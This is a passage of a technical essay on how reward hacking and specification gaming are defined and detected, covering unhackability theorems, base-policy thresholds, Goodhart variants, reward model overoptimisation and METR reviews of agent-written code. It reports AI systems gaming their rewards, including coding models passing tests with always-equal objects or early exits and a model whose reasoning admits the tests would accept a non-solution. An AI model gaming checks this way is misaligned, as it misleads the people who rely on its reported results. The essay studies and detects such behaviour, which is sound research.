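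Suppose the engineers leave out the kitchen and use the proxy [1, 1, 0]. Cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen, although the household values them equally. The proxy breaks some ties but never reverses an order, so the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair. With the proxy [1, 0, 0], cleaning only the attic scores 1, and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0. The true rewards are 1 and 2, so the proxy reverses the order and the pair is hackable.

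A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring how much each room matters. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable if the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1.5, 2], but hackable if it is [1, 1.5, 3]. In the second case, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), while the true reward ranks them the other way (2.5 against 3). This happens once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5. A judge applying the definition therefore needs to know how much the household values a clean kitchen, and most people don't specify that when they describe a task.

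### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only because the robot follows fixed plans. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy and the true reward become a hackable pair. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, gets 0.6 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders.

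Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. Their theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that there is room to adjust every action's probability slightly in any direction. On such a set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if every policy gets the same return. The set of all policies that may act at random contains an open set, so the theorem covers it.

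The paper's abstract gives a slightly different version, in which two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The theorem also allows equivalent pairs, such as a reward and the same reward doubled.

The reason is that returns are linear in *visit counts*. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

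$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a) = R \cdot F^\pi.$$

This treats the reward and the visit counts as two long lists of numbers, or vectors. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the true reward $R$ and the proxy $\hat R$, after removing any part of either that no change of policy can affect. Now change the visit counts slightly in the direction

$$v = \frac{\hat R}{|\hat R|} - \frac{R}{|R|}.$$

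The proxy return changes in proportion to $\hat R \cdot v = |\hat R|(1-\cos\theta)$ and the true return in proportion to $R \cdot v = -|R|(1-\cos\theta)$. Unless $\theta$ is zero, the proxy return rises and the true return falls, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. A small enough change always stays within an open set. A reversed pair is therefore unavoidable unless the two vectors point in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent, or one of them is zero, which makes that reward trivial. In the cleaning example, [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] are about 35° apart.

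The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best proxy return, and to the set of policies that act almost without randomness. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans showed. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a list always allows some unhackable pair that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this is only guaranteed if the visit counts don't all lie on a single line. Along a line, a non-trivial reward can only rise or fall, so any two such rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

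Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts reversals that training would be very unlikely to find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change while scoring badly on dishes. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### Doing worse than a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition to fit the cases people call reward hacking. They thought it had to meet two requirements.

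A definition of reward hacking has to specify which rewards are reasonable proxies. Training a system on the exact negative of the true reward would make the outcome worse, but it would be odd to call that hacking, because nobody would choose that reward as a proxy. The definition also has to specify how bad the outcome must be. A chatbot that produces nonsense after training on a learned reward has clearly gone wrong, but one that produces mediocre answers may not have hacked its reward.

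They meet both demands with a *base policy*, a reference way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy encounters:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{\hat R - \hat J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\hat R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

Here $J$ and $\hat J$ are weighted averages per step, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, that is, when $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{base}})$. Below this threshold, the designer might as well have used the base policy.

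One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After training on the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moved freely, which raised the average speed, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

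The table gives the true reward in each of their five settings. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and blood glucose are in thousands. The last column is the loss from training on the proxy divided by the gain from training on the true reward, both relative to the base policy.

| Setting and proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
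| Traffic: average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Blood glucose: puts the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |
| Pandemic: leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Watering tomatoes: also pays for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot: a small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tried | – |

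The ratio doesn't depend on the units, so it can be used to compare settings roughly. In traffic, training on the proxy lowered the true reward about 41 times as much as training on the true reward raised it. In the tomato task, the drop and the gain were nearly equal. Both cases get the same verdict under the definition, which depends only on whether the result is below the base.

Because any shortfall counts, the rule can also classify a negligible one as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalties for straying from the base policy. In the pandemic setting, one of them gave a median true reward of −12.29, compared with −12.26 for the base policy. Under the rule, that is reward hacking, although the difference is smaller than the spread of 0.05 between training runs. The base policy sets the threshold, but a judge still has to decide how far below it a result must fall.

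### Both definitions on the brick

In the simplified brick task, an arm that always flips the brick earns 0.25 a step under the proxy, and the clumsy arm earns 0.10. Under the true reward, the flipping arm earns 0 and the clumsy arm still earns 0.10. The two rewards rank the arms in opposite orders, so they are hackable under the definition from Skalse and colleagues.

The arm that lifts the brick properly and holds it in the air also earns 0.25 and 0, so it forms a reversed pair with the clumsy arm. The rewards would therefore remain hackable even if the engineers measured the brick from the correct point and flipping earned nothing. In this example, hackability comes from rewarding anything short of a stack. Because it is a property of the two reward functions and holds before any arm has moved, an engineer can use it to see that trouble is possible, but a judge can't use it to determine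 whether a particular arm gamed its task.

The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues does apply to a particular arm, but the result depends on the base policy. The untrained arm might seem the most natural choice. If it never stacks, its true reward is 0, the same as for an arm that flips the brick. Flipping is then no worse than the base policy, so the standard example of specification gaming isn't reward hacking under this definition. The proxy doesn't qualify as reasonable either, because the true reward never varies under this base policy, so its standard deviation is zero and its correlation with the proxy is undefined.

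With the clumsy arm as the base, the proxy and the true reward are equal at every step the arm takes, so their correlation is 1. Flipping now counts as hacking because it earns 0, which is below the threshold of 0.10. The threshold would be much higher if the base were the policies that Popov and colleagues ended up with, which stacked the bricks in 95.5% of trials.

| Base policy | Always flips | Honestly stacks 5% of the time | Honestly stacks 90% of the time |
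|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained arm (0) | Not hacking | Not hacking | Not hacking |
| Clumsy arm (0.10) | Hacking | Hacking | Not hacking |
| Final policy of Popov and colleagues (0.955) | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking |

No row separates the arm that flips from the arm that tries to stack and usually fails, because the definition compares only how well the arms do. A judge needs other evidence to distinguish gaming from poor skill. Also, if the base is too good, respectable work counts as hacking. A fair base is whatever people would have used if they hadn't trained the system, which for this task might be an existing controller or a person operating the arm. A judge should choose the base before seeing the results, for the same reason as with the intended outcome.

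Laidlaw and colleagues use the word "hackable" differently. They call a proxy hackable if an *optimal* policy for it does worse than the base policy. The optimal policy for the brick reward stacks every time, so by their definition the reward isn't hackable, even when an arm that got stuck at flipping has hacked it.

Neither definition helps choose the true reward. If the outcome were defined as "the brick's underside is high", flipping the brick would earn a perfect true reward, and no base policy could do better. In the chatbot setting, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. They didn't train a chatbot on it because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

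### Falling from a peak, or short of the best

Some more recent work puts the threshold elsewhere. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers starts at 50, rises to 70 as developers optimise a proxy, and then falls to 60 as they keep going. Quality is still above its base of 50, but the last stage of optimisation made the answers worse, and a judge might reasonably want a name for that.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define hacking by this fall from the peak. They study methods such as best-of-$n$, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. As $n$ grows, the proxy score of the chosen answer rises, and the *hacking threshold* is the point beyond which the true reward falls. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, the true reward changes direction at most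 once. A developer who can measure the true reward on some examples can therefore search for the peak without worrying that a higher one lies further on.

If the true reward falls from the start, they call it "immediate decline" and list it separately from reward hacking. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, it would clearly be reward hacking if the proxy was reasonable.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* looks for a similar signal, a rise in the proxy return and a fall in the true return between successive steps of optimisation. It adds that this isn't a complete definition, since an exploit may be present from the start or may raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. An arm that goes from doing nothing to flipping the brick is an example of the second case. Its true reward stays at 0, so the signal never appears.

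A stricter standard is the best result that the system could have achieved. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. Let $w_i$ be how much people value quality $i$, $r_i$ how much the evaluation rewards it, and $\lambda$ how far the evaluation, as opposed to what people value, drives the agent. The *distortion index* is

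$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\dfrac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation measures quality } i \\[2mm] 1-\lambda & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose people care equally about whether a program works and whether anyone can maintain it, but the evaluation measures only whether it works. Let $r_i = w_i$ for the measured quality and $\lambda = 0.5$. Then the index is 1 for working and 0.5 for being maintainable. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the first and 20% into the second. People would have wanted an even split, which gives a total value of $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$. The agent's split gives $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} \approx 1.34$, a loss of about 5%.

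Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind is inevitable whenever an evaluation omits a quality and has any influence on the agent, which they call reward hacking. With the threshold set at the best possible result, every such agent counts as reward hacking, so the label no longer distinguishes a slightly untidy program from one that detects its tests. The index is more useful for predicting which qualities will suffer and by how much.

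### Grading the gap

A judge can also require a reversal to exceed a minimum size. Skalse and colleagues suggested ignoring a reversal unless the true returns of the two policies differ by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a related rule for world models, which are simulators or learned predictions of how an environment behaves. Here a reversal means that one policy looks better than another in the world model but is worse in reality, and it counts only if the difference exceeds $\varepsilon$ in both.

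These versions can disagree even about the simplified brick. Suppose one arm always flips the brick, while another stacks it a fraction $p$ of the time and otherwise leaves it alone. Their proxy returns differ by $0.25 - p$ and their true returns by $p$. If only the true difference matters, the reversal can be almost 0.25, when $p$ is just under 0.25. If both differences must exceed $\varepsilon$, the largest reversal is 0.125, when $p$ is 0.125. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the rewards are hackable under the suggestion from Skalse and colleagues but not under the stricter rule. A fixed $\varepsilon$ also brings back the problem of units.

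For world models, the paper shows that the possible size of a reversal grows with how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is $\gamma$, and the simulator's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most $\delta$ in total variation, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. No reversal can exceed $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 10, or 10% of the largest possible return. A simulator that is accurate enough for short tasks may therefore rank policies badly on long ones.

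Some definitions don't include a number. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as the proxy being *much* greater than the true reward for some state and action, but doesn't specify how much. A flipped brick earns 0.25 where the true reward is 0, and the definition doesn't settle whether that gap is large enough to count as hacking.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, replace the single threshold with four grades. They ask what happens to the goal as we select for ever higher values of the proxy:

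- *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal falls towards its minimum.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe hacking as a breakdown in the correlation between proxy and true reward under optimisation, but their formal test also requires the true reward to fall below the base policy's. This requirement is needed because, in the cases graded benign, the correlation breaks without causing harm.

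### When nobody can write down the true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the base policy but drop the assumption of a single known true reward. They consider every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and judge a policy by the worst of them. If $x$ is the policy's improvement over the base in proxy reward, and we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, then

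$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}) \;\geq\; r\,x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}.$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently a policy and the base policy distribute their time over states and actions. The larger it is, the less reassuring a given proxy improvement is. With $r = 0.6$, a policy that improves the proxy by 1 must improve the true reward by at least 0.6 if $\chi^2 = 1$, but could reduce it by 1.0 if $\chi^2 = 5$.

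The guarantee doesn't cover situations that the base policy never reaches, because the correlation places no limit on the true reward there. If the clumsy arm is the base, the correlation can't rule out an arbitrarily low true reward for flipping the brick, or for an excellent new way of stacking. The method therefore makes sense as a precaution during training, but a judge can't use it to show that a policy did badly. It also needs a value for $r$, which nobody can calculate without some knowledge of the true reward.

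People may still be able to compare two results when they can't score either. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, show people the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy next to that of a reference policy, and use their preferences between the two to correct the reward. The reference policy can be a poor one because it is used only for comparison and doesn't set a threshold. They call a proxy misspecified if its optimal policy achieves less than the best possible true return. The simplified brick reward isn't misspecified in this sense, since its optimal policy stacks every time.

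Other researchers avoid the question of size by counting forbidden acts. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a coding agent that edits its test files has hacked the reward even if its final answer is correct. The check compares a digital fingerprint of each file before and after the run, and reading the files doesn't count. This definition suits the experiment because some conditions prohibit changing the tests whatever the result. Readers can use a breakdown in an appendix to work out the figures under a definition based on outcomes. A correct answer isn't always enough in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* either, because the true reward can also require complete and sound reasoning. When it does, a correct answer that a model took from a loophole has a low true reward.

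Researchers who count acts of cheating report a rate, so they have to decide what to divide by. *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides the number of confirmed cheating programs by the number that pass the visible tests. If a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 50 pass and 20 of those cheat, its rate is 40%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 2%, but that figure mostly reflects how rarely the model passes. A model whose programs all failed would score 0% without having shown any resistance to cheating.

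## Ruling out noise, selection effects and honest failure

A large gap between score and outcome doesn't by itself show that a system gamed its task. The score may be due to luck, or the system may have tried to do the job and failed. The judge still has to find out why the outcome is missing.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can separate it from the goal:

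- *Regressional*: picking the highest scores on an imperfect measure also picks out the measure's errors.
- *Extremal*: strong selection reaches situations where the measure and the goal no longer go together. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.
- *Causal*: somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal, as when a teacher raises students' marks by hand.
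- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The brick flip resembles the cobra story. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of that story, an agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that had stayed constant in the situations the rule-maker considered. The designers of the brick task pictured an upright brick, and the arm turned the brick over. Regressional divergence is different because it can occur when no agent has done anything to the measure.

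### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose developers score 1,000 candidate answers and keep the best. Each score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's real value and $X$ is noise. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the expected value of an answer that scores $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V) + \operatorname{var}(X)}$$

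The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts value from score, which is the covariance of $V$ and $U$ divided by the variance of $U$. Because the noise is independent of the value, that covariance equals $\operatorname{var}(V)$.

If both variances are 1, scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. The formula halves this, so the winner's true value is about 2.3 on average.

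The winner's score is twice its real value, but choosing it was still sensible, because an answer picked at random is worth 0 on average and even developers who could see the true values would get only 3.2. No answer exploited anything, since each already had its value and its luck before anyone compared them. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this gap between score and value "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure.

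*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to beat: "just use Bayes!" In this example, that means expecting 2.3 from an answer that scores 4.6. A judge can then compare the outcome with this expectation. Among answers that score 4.6, real values vary around 2.3 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. A winner worth 1.5 is therefore unremarkable, but one worth 0 is more than three standard deviations below expectation. That would happen less than once in a thousand times, so the judge should look for another cause. The judge needs estimates of both variances, and can get them by scoring the same answers several times if the noise changes each time.

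### When luck takes the whole gain

This reassuring result relies on noise that almost never produces extreme values. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that enormous values are rare but still turn up. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed noise can remove the benefit of selection altogether. If value and noise are independent, and the noise has a heavy enough tail compared with the value, then

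$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As developers raise the threshold $t$, the answers that pass it become no better on average than answers picked at random. But if the noise has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the passing answers grows without limit.

For example, suppose the 1,000 answers are the same but the noise exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. The largest error will typically be about 38 and the second largest about 24. Differences of a point or two in real value then hardly affect which answer scores highest, and the average real value of the top-scoring answer falls from 2.3 to about 0.1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are even negatively correlated among the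 top scores.

A judge who sees only the selected answer will find a very high score and almost no value, just as they would if the system had gamed the task. But the score is high here because the developers picked the answer whose score chance error had inflated the most.

After training, such an error may no longer be due to luck alone. Developers who train a chatbot on a learned reward usually penalise it for departing from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence. This is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty may not help if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail.

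In the example above, an error larger than 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. A new model that produces such errors in 1% of its answers gains at least 10 points of reward on average, and its KL divergence from the original model is about $0.01 \times \ln(0.01/10^{-6}) \approx 0.09$. A model that produces errors above a million, but only once in 100,000 answers, also gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.00016. A model that learns to reproduce such errors can therefore exploit them for a large reward without improving its answers or departing much from the original.

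Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, a chatbot from Meta, were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards, and found none with a reward high enough to outweigh the penalty. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, although the scores can't prove it. The theory's favourable result also assumes that errors are independent of value, which they think is false in practice.

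### Reward models that developers push too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that when a system is optimised against a learned reward, real value eventually falls as the score rises. If normal, independent noise were the only problem, real value would keep rising with the score. The researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a small model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ (keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ answers), and tracked the large model's score.

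For best-of-$n$, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depending on the small model. The curve rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more than that makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

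Gao and colleagues attributed the two parts of the curve to different causes. Part of the gap comes from regressional divergence, which makes real quality rise more slowly than the score from the start. They thought the later fall in real quality was mainly extremal. For example, if longer answers were always better in the small model's training data, the model may give higher scores to ever longer answers, although past some point extra length adds nothing. They had seen optimised chatbots give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

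They didn't expect adversarial effects, because they considered the chatbots too weak to manipulate the reward model, and they warned that their curves might not hold for stronger systems. The single peak in the best-of-$n$ curve is consistent with what Khalaf and colleagues later proved about such selection methods.

More recent experiments can show what causes the fall. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on tests with three known weaknesses. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, stopping before a test could fail, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. The models saw the programming problem but not the tests or the list of weaknesses. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the weak tests rose to 0.86. The pass rate on complete tests peaked at 0.49 after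 about 100 training steps and then fell to 0.12, while the share of programs that passed only the weak tests rose to about 0.65. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, but in this experiment the researchers could inspect the programs and find the exploits.

### Code that passes its tests but can't be merged

A system can also fail to achieve the intended outcome because it isn't good enough. Two studies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show how easily a judge could mistake such a failure for gaming. Both concern changes that AI agents proposed to open-source software projects. A project's maintainers review each change and decide whether to merge it (add it to the official code).

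In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. It passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. They estimated that the changes that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours.

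| Problem in the agent's change | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Three of the four passing changes achieved the intended outcome if that outcome is a working function, but none did if it is a change the maintainers can merge. Under the second standard, all four would count as specification gaming on a literal reading of the 2020 definition.

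That verdict seems wrong. The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR checked that none of the passing changes had special-cased them. Poor documentation didn't help the agent pass either, and it was about as common in failing changes as in passing ones. With only four passing changes, the rates are weak evidence, but they are consistent with an agent that worked on the task and neglected parts of it.

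The passing change with a faulty main function is harder to classify. It passed only because the tests missed the fault, so its success depended on a flaw in the measure. But an agent that couldn't see the tests had no reason to write a fault that they would miss. With complete tests, it would presumably have written the same code and failed. A judge therefore needs to ask whether the flaw explains the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

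In several other runs, the agent found the human developer's finished solution online. METR excluded these runs because it wanted to measure what the agent could do.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. All the changes in the main comparison had passed the benchmark's tests. After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR concluded that the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of them.

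The adjustment was necessary because maintainers don't always agree with past decisions. METR also gave them 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% got a score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. A single rejection is weak evidence that a change is bad, because about a third of the human changes were rejected too.

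The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes:

- *Code quality.* The code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. The change may have fixed the problem, and calling the outcome missing requires a broader outcome than a fix.
- *Damage to other code.* The change fixed the problem but broke something else. This is a more serious failure, but usually still a mistake.
- *Core functionality.* The change didn't solve the problem or contained bugs. A change that had exploited the tests would probably also be in this category, because METR had no separate one for cheating.

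Only the third category is likely to contain much gaming, and a judge would have to read those changes to find it. METR doesn't treat the results as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may differ for later models.

None of this rules out a flaw in training. METR notes that developers increasingly train models on rewards that a program can check. If passing tests earned reward and writing documentation didn't, a model may have learned to neglect documentation. The reward would then have diverged from what the developers wanted, even though the agent didn't game the task it was given. To establish this, a judge would need the training rewards, which METR didn't have.

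Tests can also make honest work look like failure. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could reject correct fixes or fail because of the operating system. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can reject correct fixes because developers often write them to check one particular change, which another good solution may not match. METR looked for this error in a sample of 27 problems from the later, human-checked version and found it in one.

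### Watching the flowers

Sometimes a system seeks out the noise. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. The game involves long journeys between towns, and an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything the game rewards. Whidden therefore added a reward for novelty. The program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed from all of them by more than a threshold.

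At first this worked, and the agent quickly found its way out of the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, which had animated flowers and water and wandering characters. Their movements kept producing new screens. If five characters can each stand in ten places, for example, they can produce 100,000 different screens. The agent could collect novelty rewards more easily by standing there than by walking to the next town.

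Each new screen was due to chance, as in the example of the 1,000 answers. In that example, the noise was spread over all the answers and the developers picked a lucky one, whereas Whidden's agent had learned where the noise was and stayed there, so it reliably earned the reward. It satisfied the proxy, new screens, without achieving the intended outcome, exploring the game. This is gaming by the divergence test, even though random variation supplied the reward.

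The repair supports that verdict, because the agent began to explore the rest of the map once Whidden raised the threshold so that small animations no longer counted as new. The flaw explains the agent's behaviour as well as its score. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because an agent rewarded for novelty might stay in front of a screen of static forever. Dharna and colleagues point out that the problem required a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that sees raw pixels. If the agent had registered only "there are flowers here", the flowers would soon have stopped counting as new.

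### Telling the explanations apart

Several kinds of evidence can distinguish between a lucky score, an honest failure and gaming. The table shows the result a judge would expect under each explanation.

| Check | Lucky score | Honest failure | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the system again | The score falls back | The weakness returns | The trick returns |
| Optimise harder | The gap grows, but the outcome usually improves | The gap shrinks as skill improves | The gap grows, and the outcome stalls or gets worse |
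| Remove the flaw and let the system learn or act again | Little changes | The behaviour stays the same | The behaviour changes |
| Read the reasoning | Nothing about the measure | An attempt at the real task | Sometimes a plan to satisfy the check |

**Repeating a measurement** works well when the noise changes each time. An answer that won with 4.6 in the earlier example would score about 2.3 on average if developers measured it again. But a reward model usually gives the same answer the same score, so measuring that answer again wouldn't reveal the error. Having the system produce new answers works better. Judges can also stop too early. If a system uses a trick in 2% of its runs, ten runs will contain no example of it about 82% of the time.

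**Growth of the gap** can mislead a judge who looks only at its size, because regressional divergence also makes the gap grow. With 10 candidates instead of 1,000, the winner scores about 2.2 and is worth 1.1. With a million, it scores about 6.9 and is worth 3.4. The gap has tripled, although every increase in selection improved the result. A fall in the real outcome is better evidence of something other than ordinary noise, but it doesn't identify the cause, since a reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar answers. A system that exploited the measure from the start may show no growth in the gap.

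**Removing the flaw** is the most direct check, as Whidden's repair shows, but a system may have more than one way to exploit a measure. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some weaknesses in their tests, the models exploited the ones that remained. A judge who fixes one flaw and sees the score stay high might therefore wrongly conclude that the work was honest. The repair can also have unintended effects, such as failing honest programs because the stricter tests reject an unusual but correct format.

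**The model's reasoning** can reveal a plan that the result doesn't. Beigi and colleagues describe a model that, at three stages of training, solved the same sorting task with an object that counted as equal to anything. Its explanation for this trick changed from a mistake to an open admission. At step 40, its reasoning treated the trick as a correct solution. At step 80, it expressed doubt about whether the object "truly counts". By step 140, it stated that the trick didn't solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

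Detectors that use such reasoning can do badly without it. Belenky and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cheating in records of AI agents' work. They scored it by the probability that it would rate a random case of cheating as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.95 with the agents' reasoning included and 0.62 with the reasoning removed. A second network, trained without the reasoning, scored 0.76. Many of the cases it missed consisted of listing and reading files, which honest agents also do.

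Model judges are more reliable in clear cases. In *EvilGenie*, a language model was very good at recognising unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But a check can become less reliable even if developers never train against it. In *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against a language-model monitor sometimes reduced the accuracy of a separate deception detector that read the model's internal activity. Training against the detector sometimes made the monitor worse too.

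A judge can test the measure by making **controlled changes to the output**. In an evaluator stress test, the judge changes a feature that shouldn't matter, separately changes the content, and compares the effects on the score. Suppose a chatbot's answer scores 6 out of 10. The judge pads it with repetition, and the score rises to 8. The judge then replaces a correct step in the original answer with a wrong one, and the score falls only to 5.9. The evaluator is evidently more sensitive to length than to correctness.

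That result shows that the chatbot could exploit the evaluator, but not that it did. The judge also needs to know whether the chatbot's answers grew longer during training and whether the extra length added anything useful. The changes can also be faulty, since a longer version may explain the answer better and so deserve some of its extra marks.

Automatic detectors often look for unusual statistics. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors that looked for signs such as a change in the ratio of proxy reward to true reward, strange sequences of actions and extreme scores. They tested the detectors on 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled. About 78% of the flagged episodes were real cases of reward hacking, and the detectors found about 82% of all such cases. These rates are useful for choosing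 episodes to inspect, but too low to establish that an agent gamed its task. An agent that has discovered an excellent new strategy may also act strangely and score extremely well.

### Whether gaming requires intent

If the 2020 definition required intent, it would exclude many of the standard examples. Whidden's agent had no information that anyone wanted it to explore. Dharna and colleagues say the same about the NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels killing monsters, since the score was their only signal.

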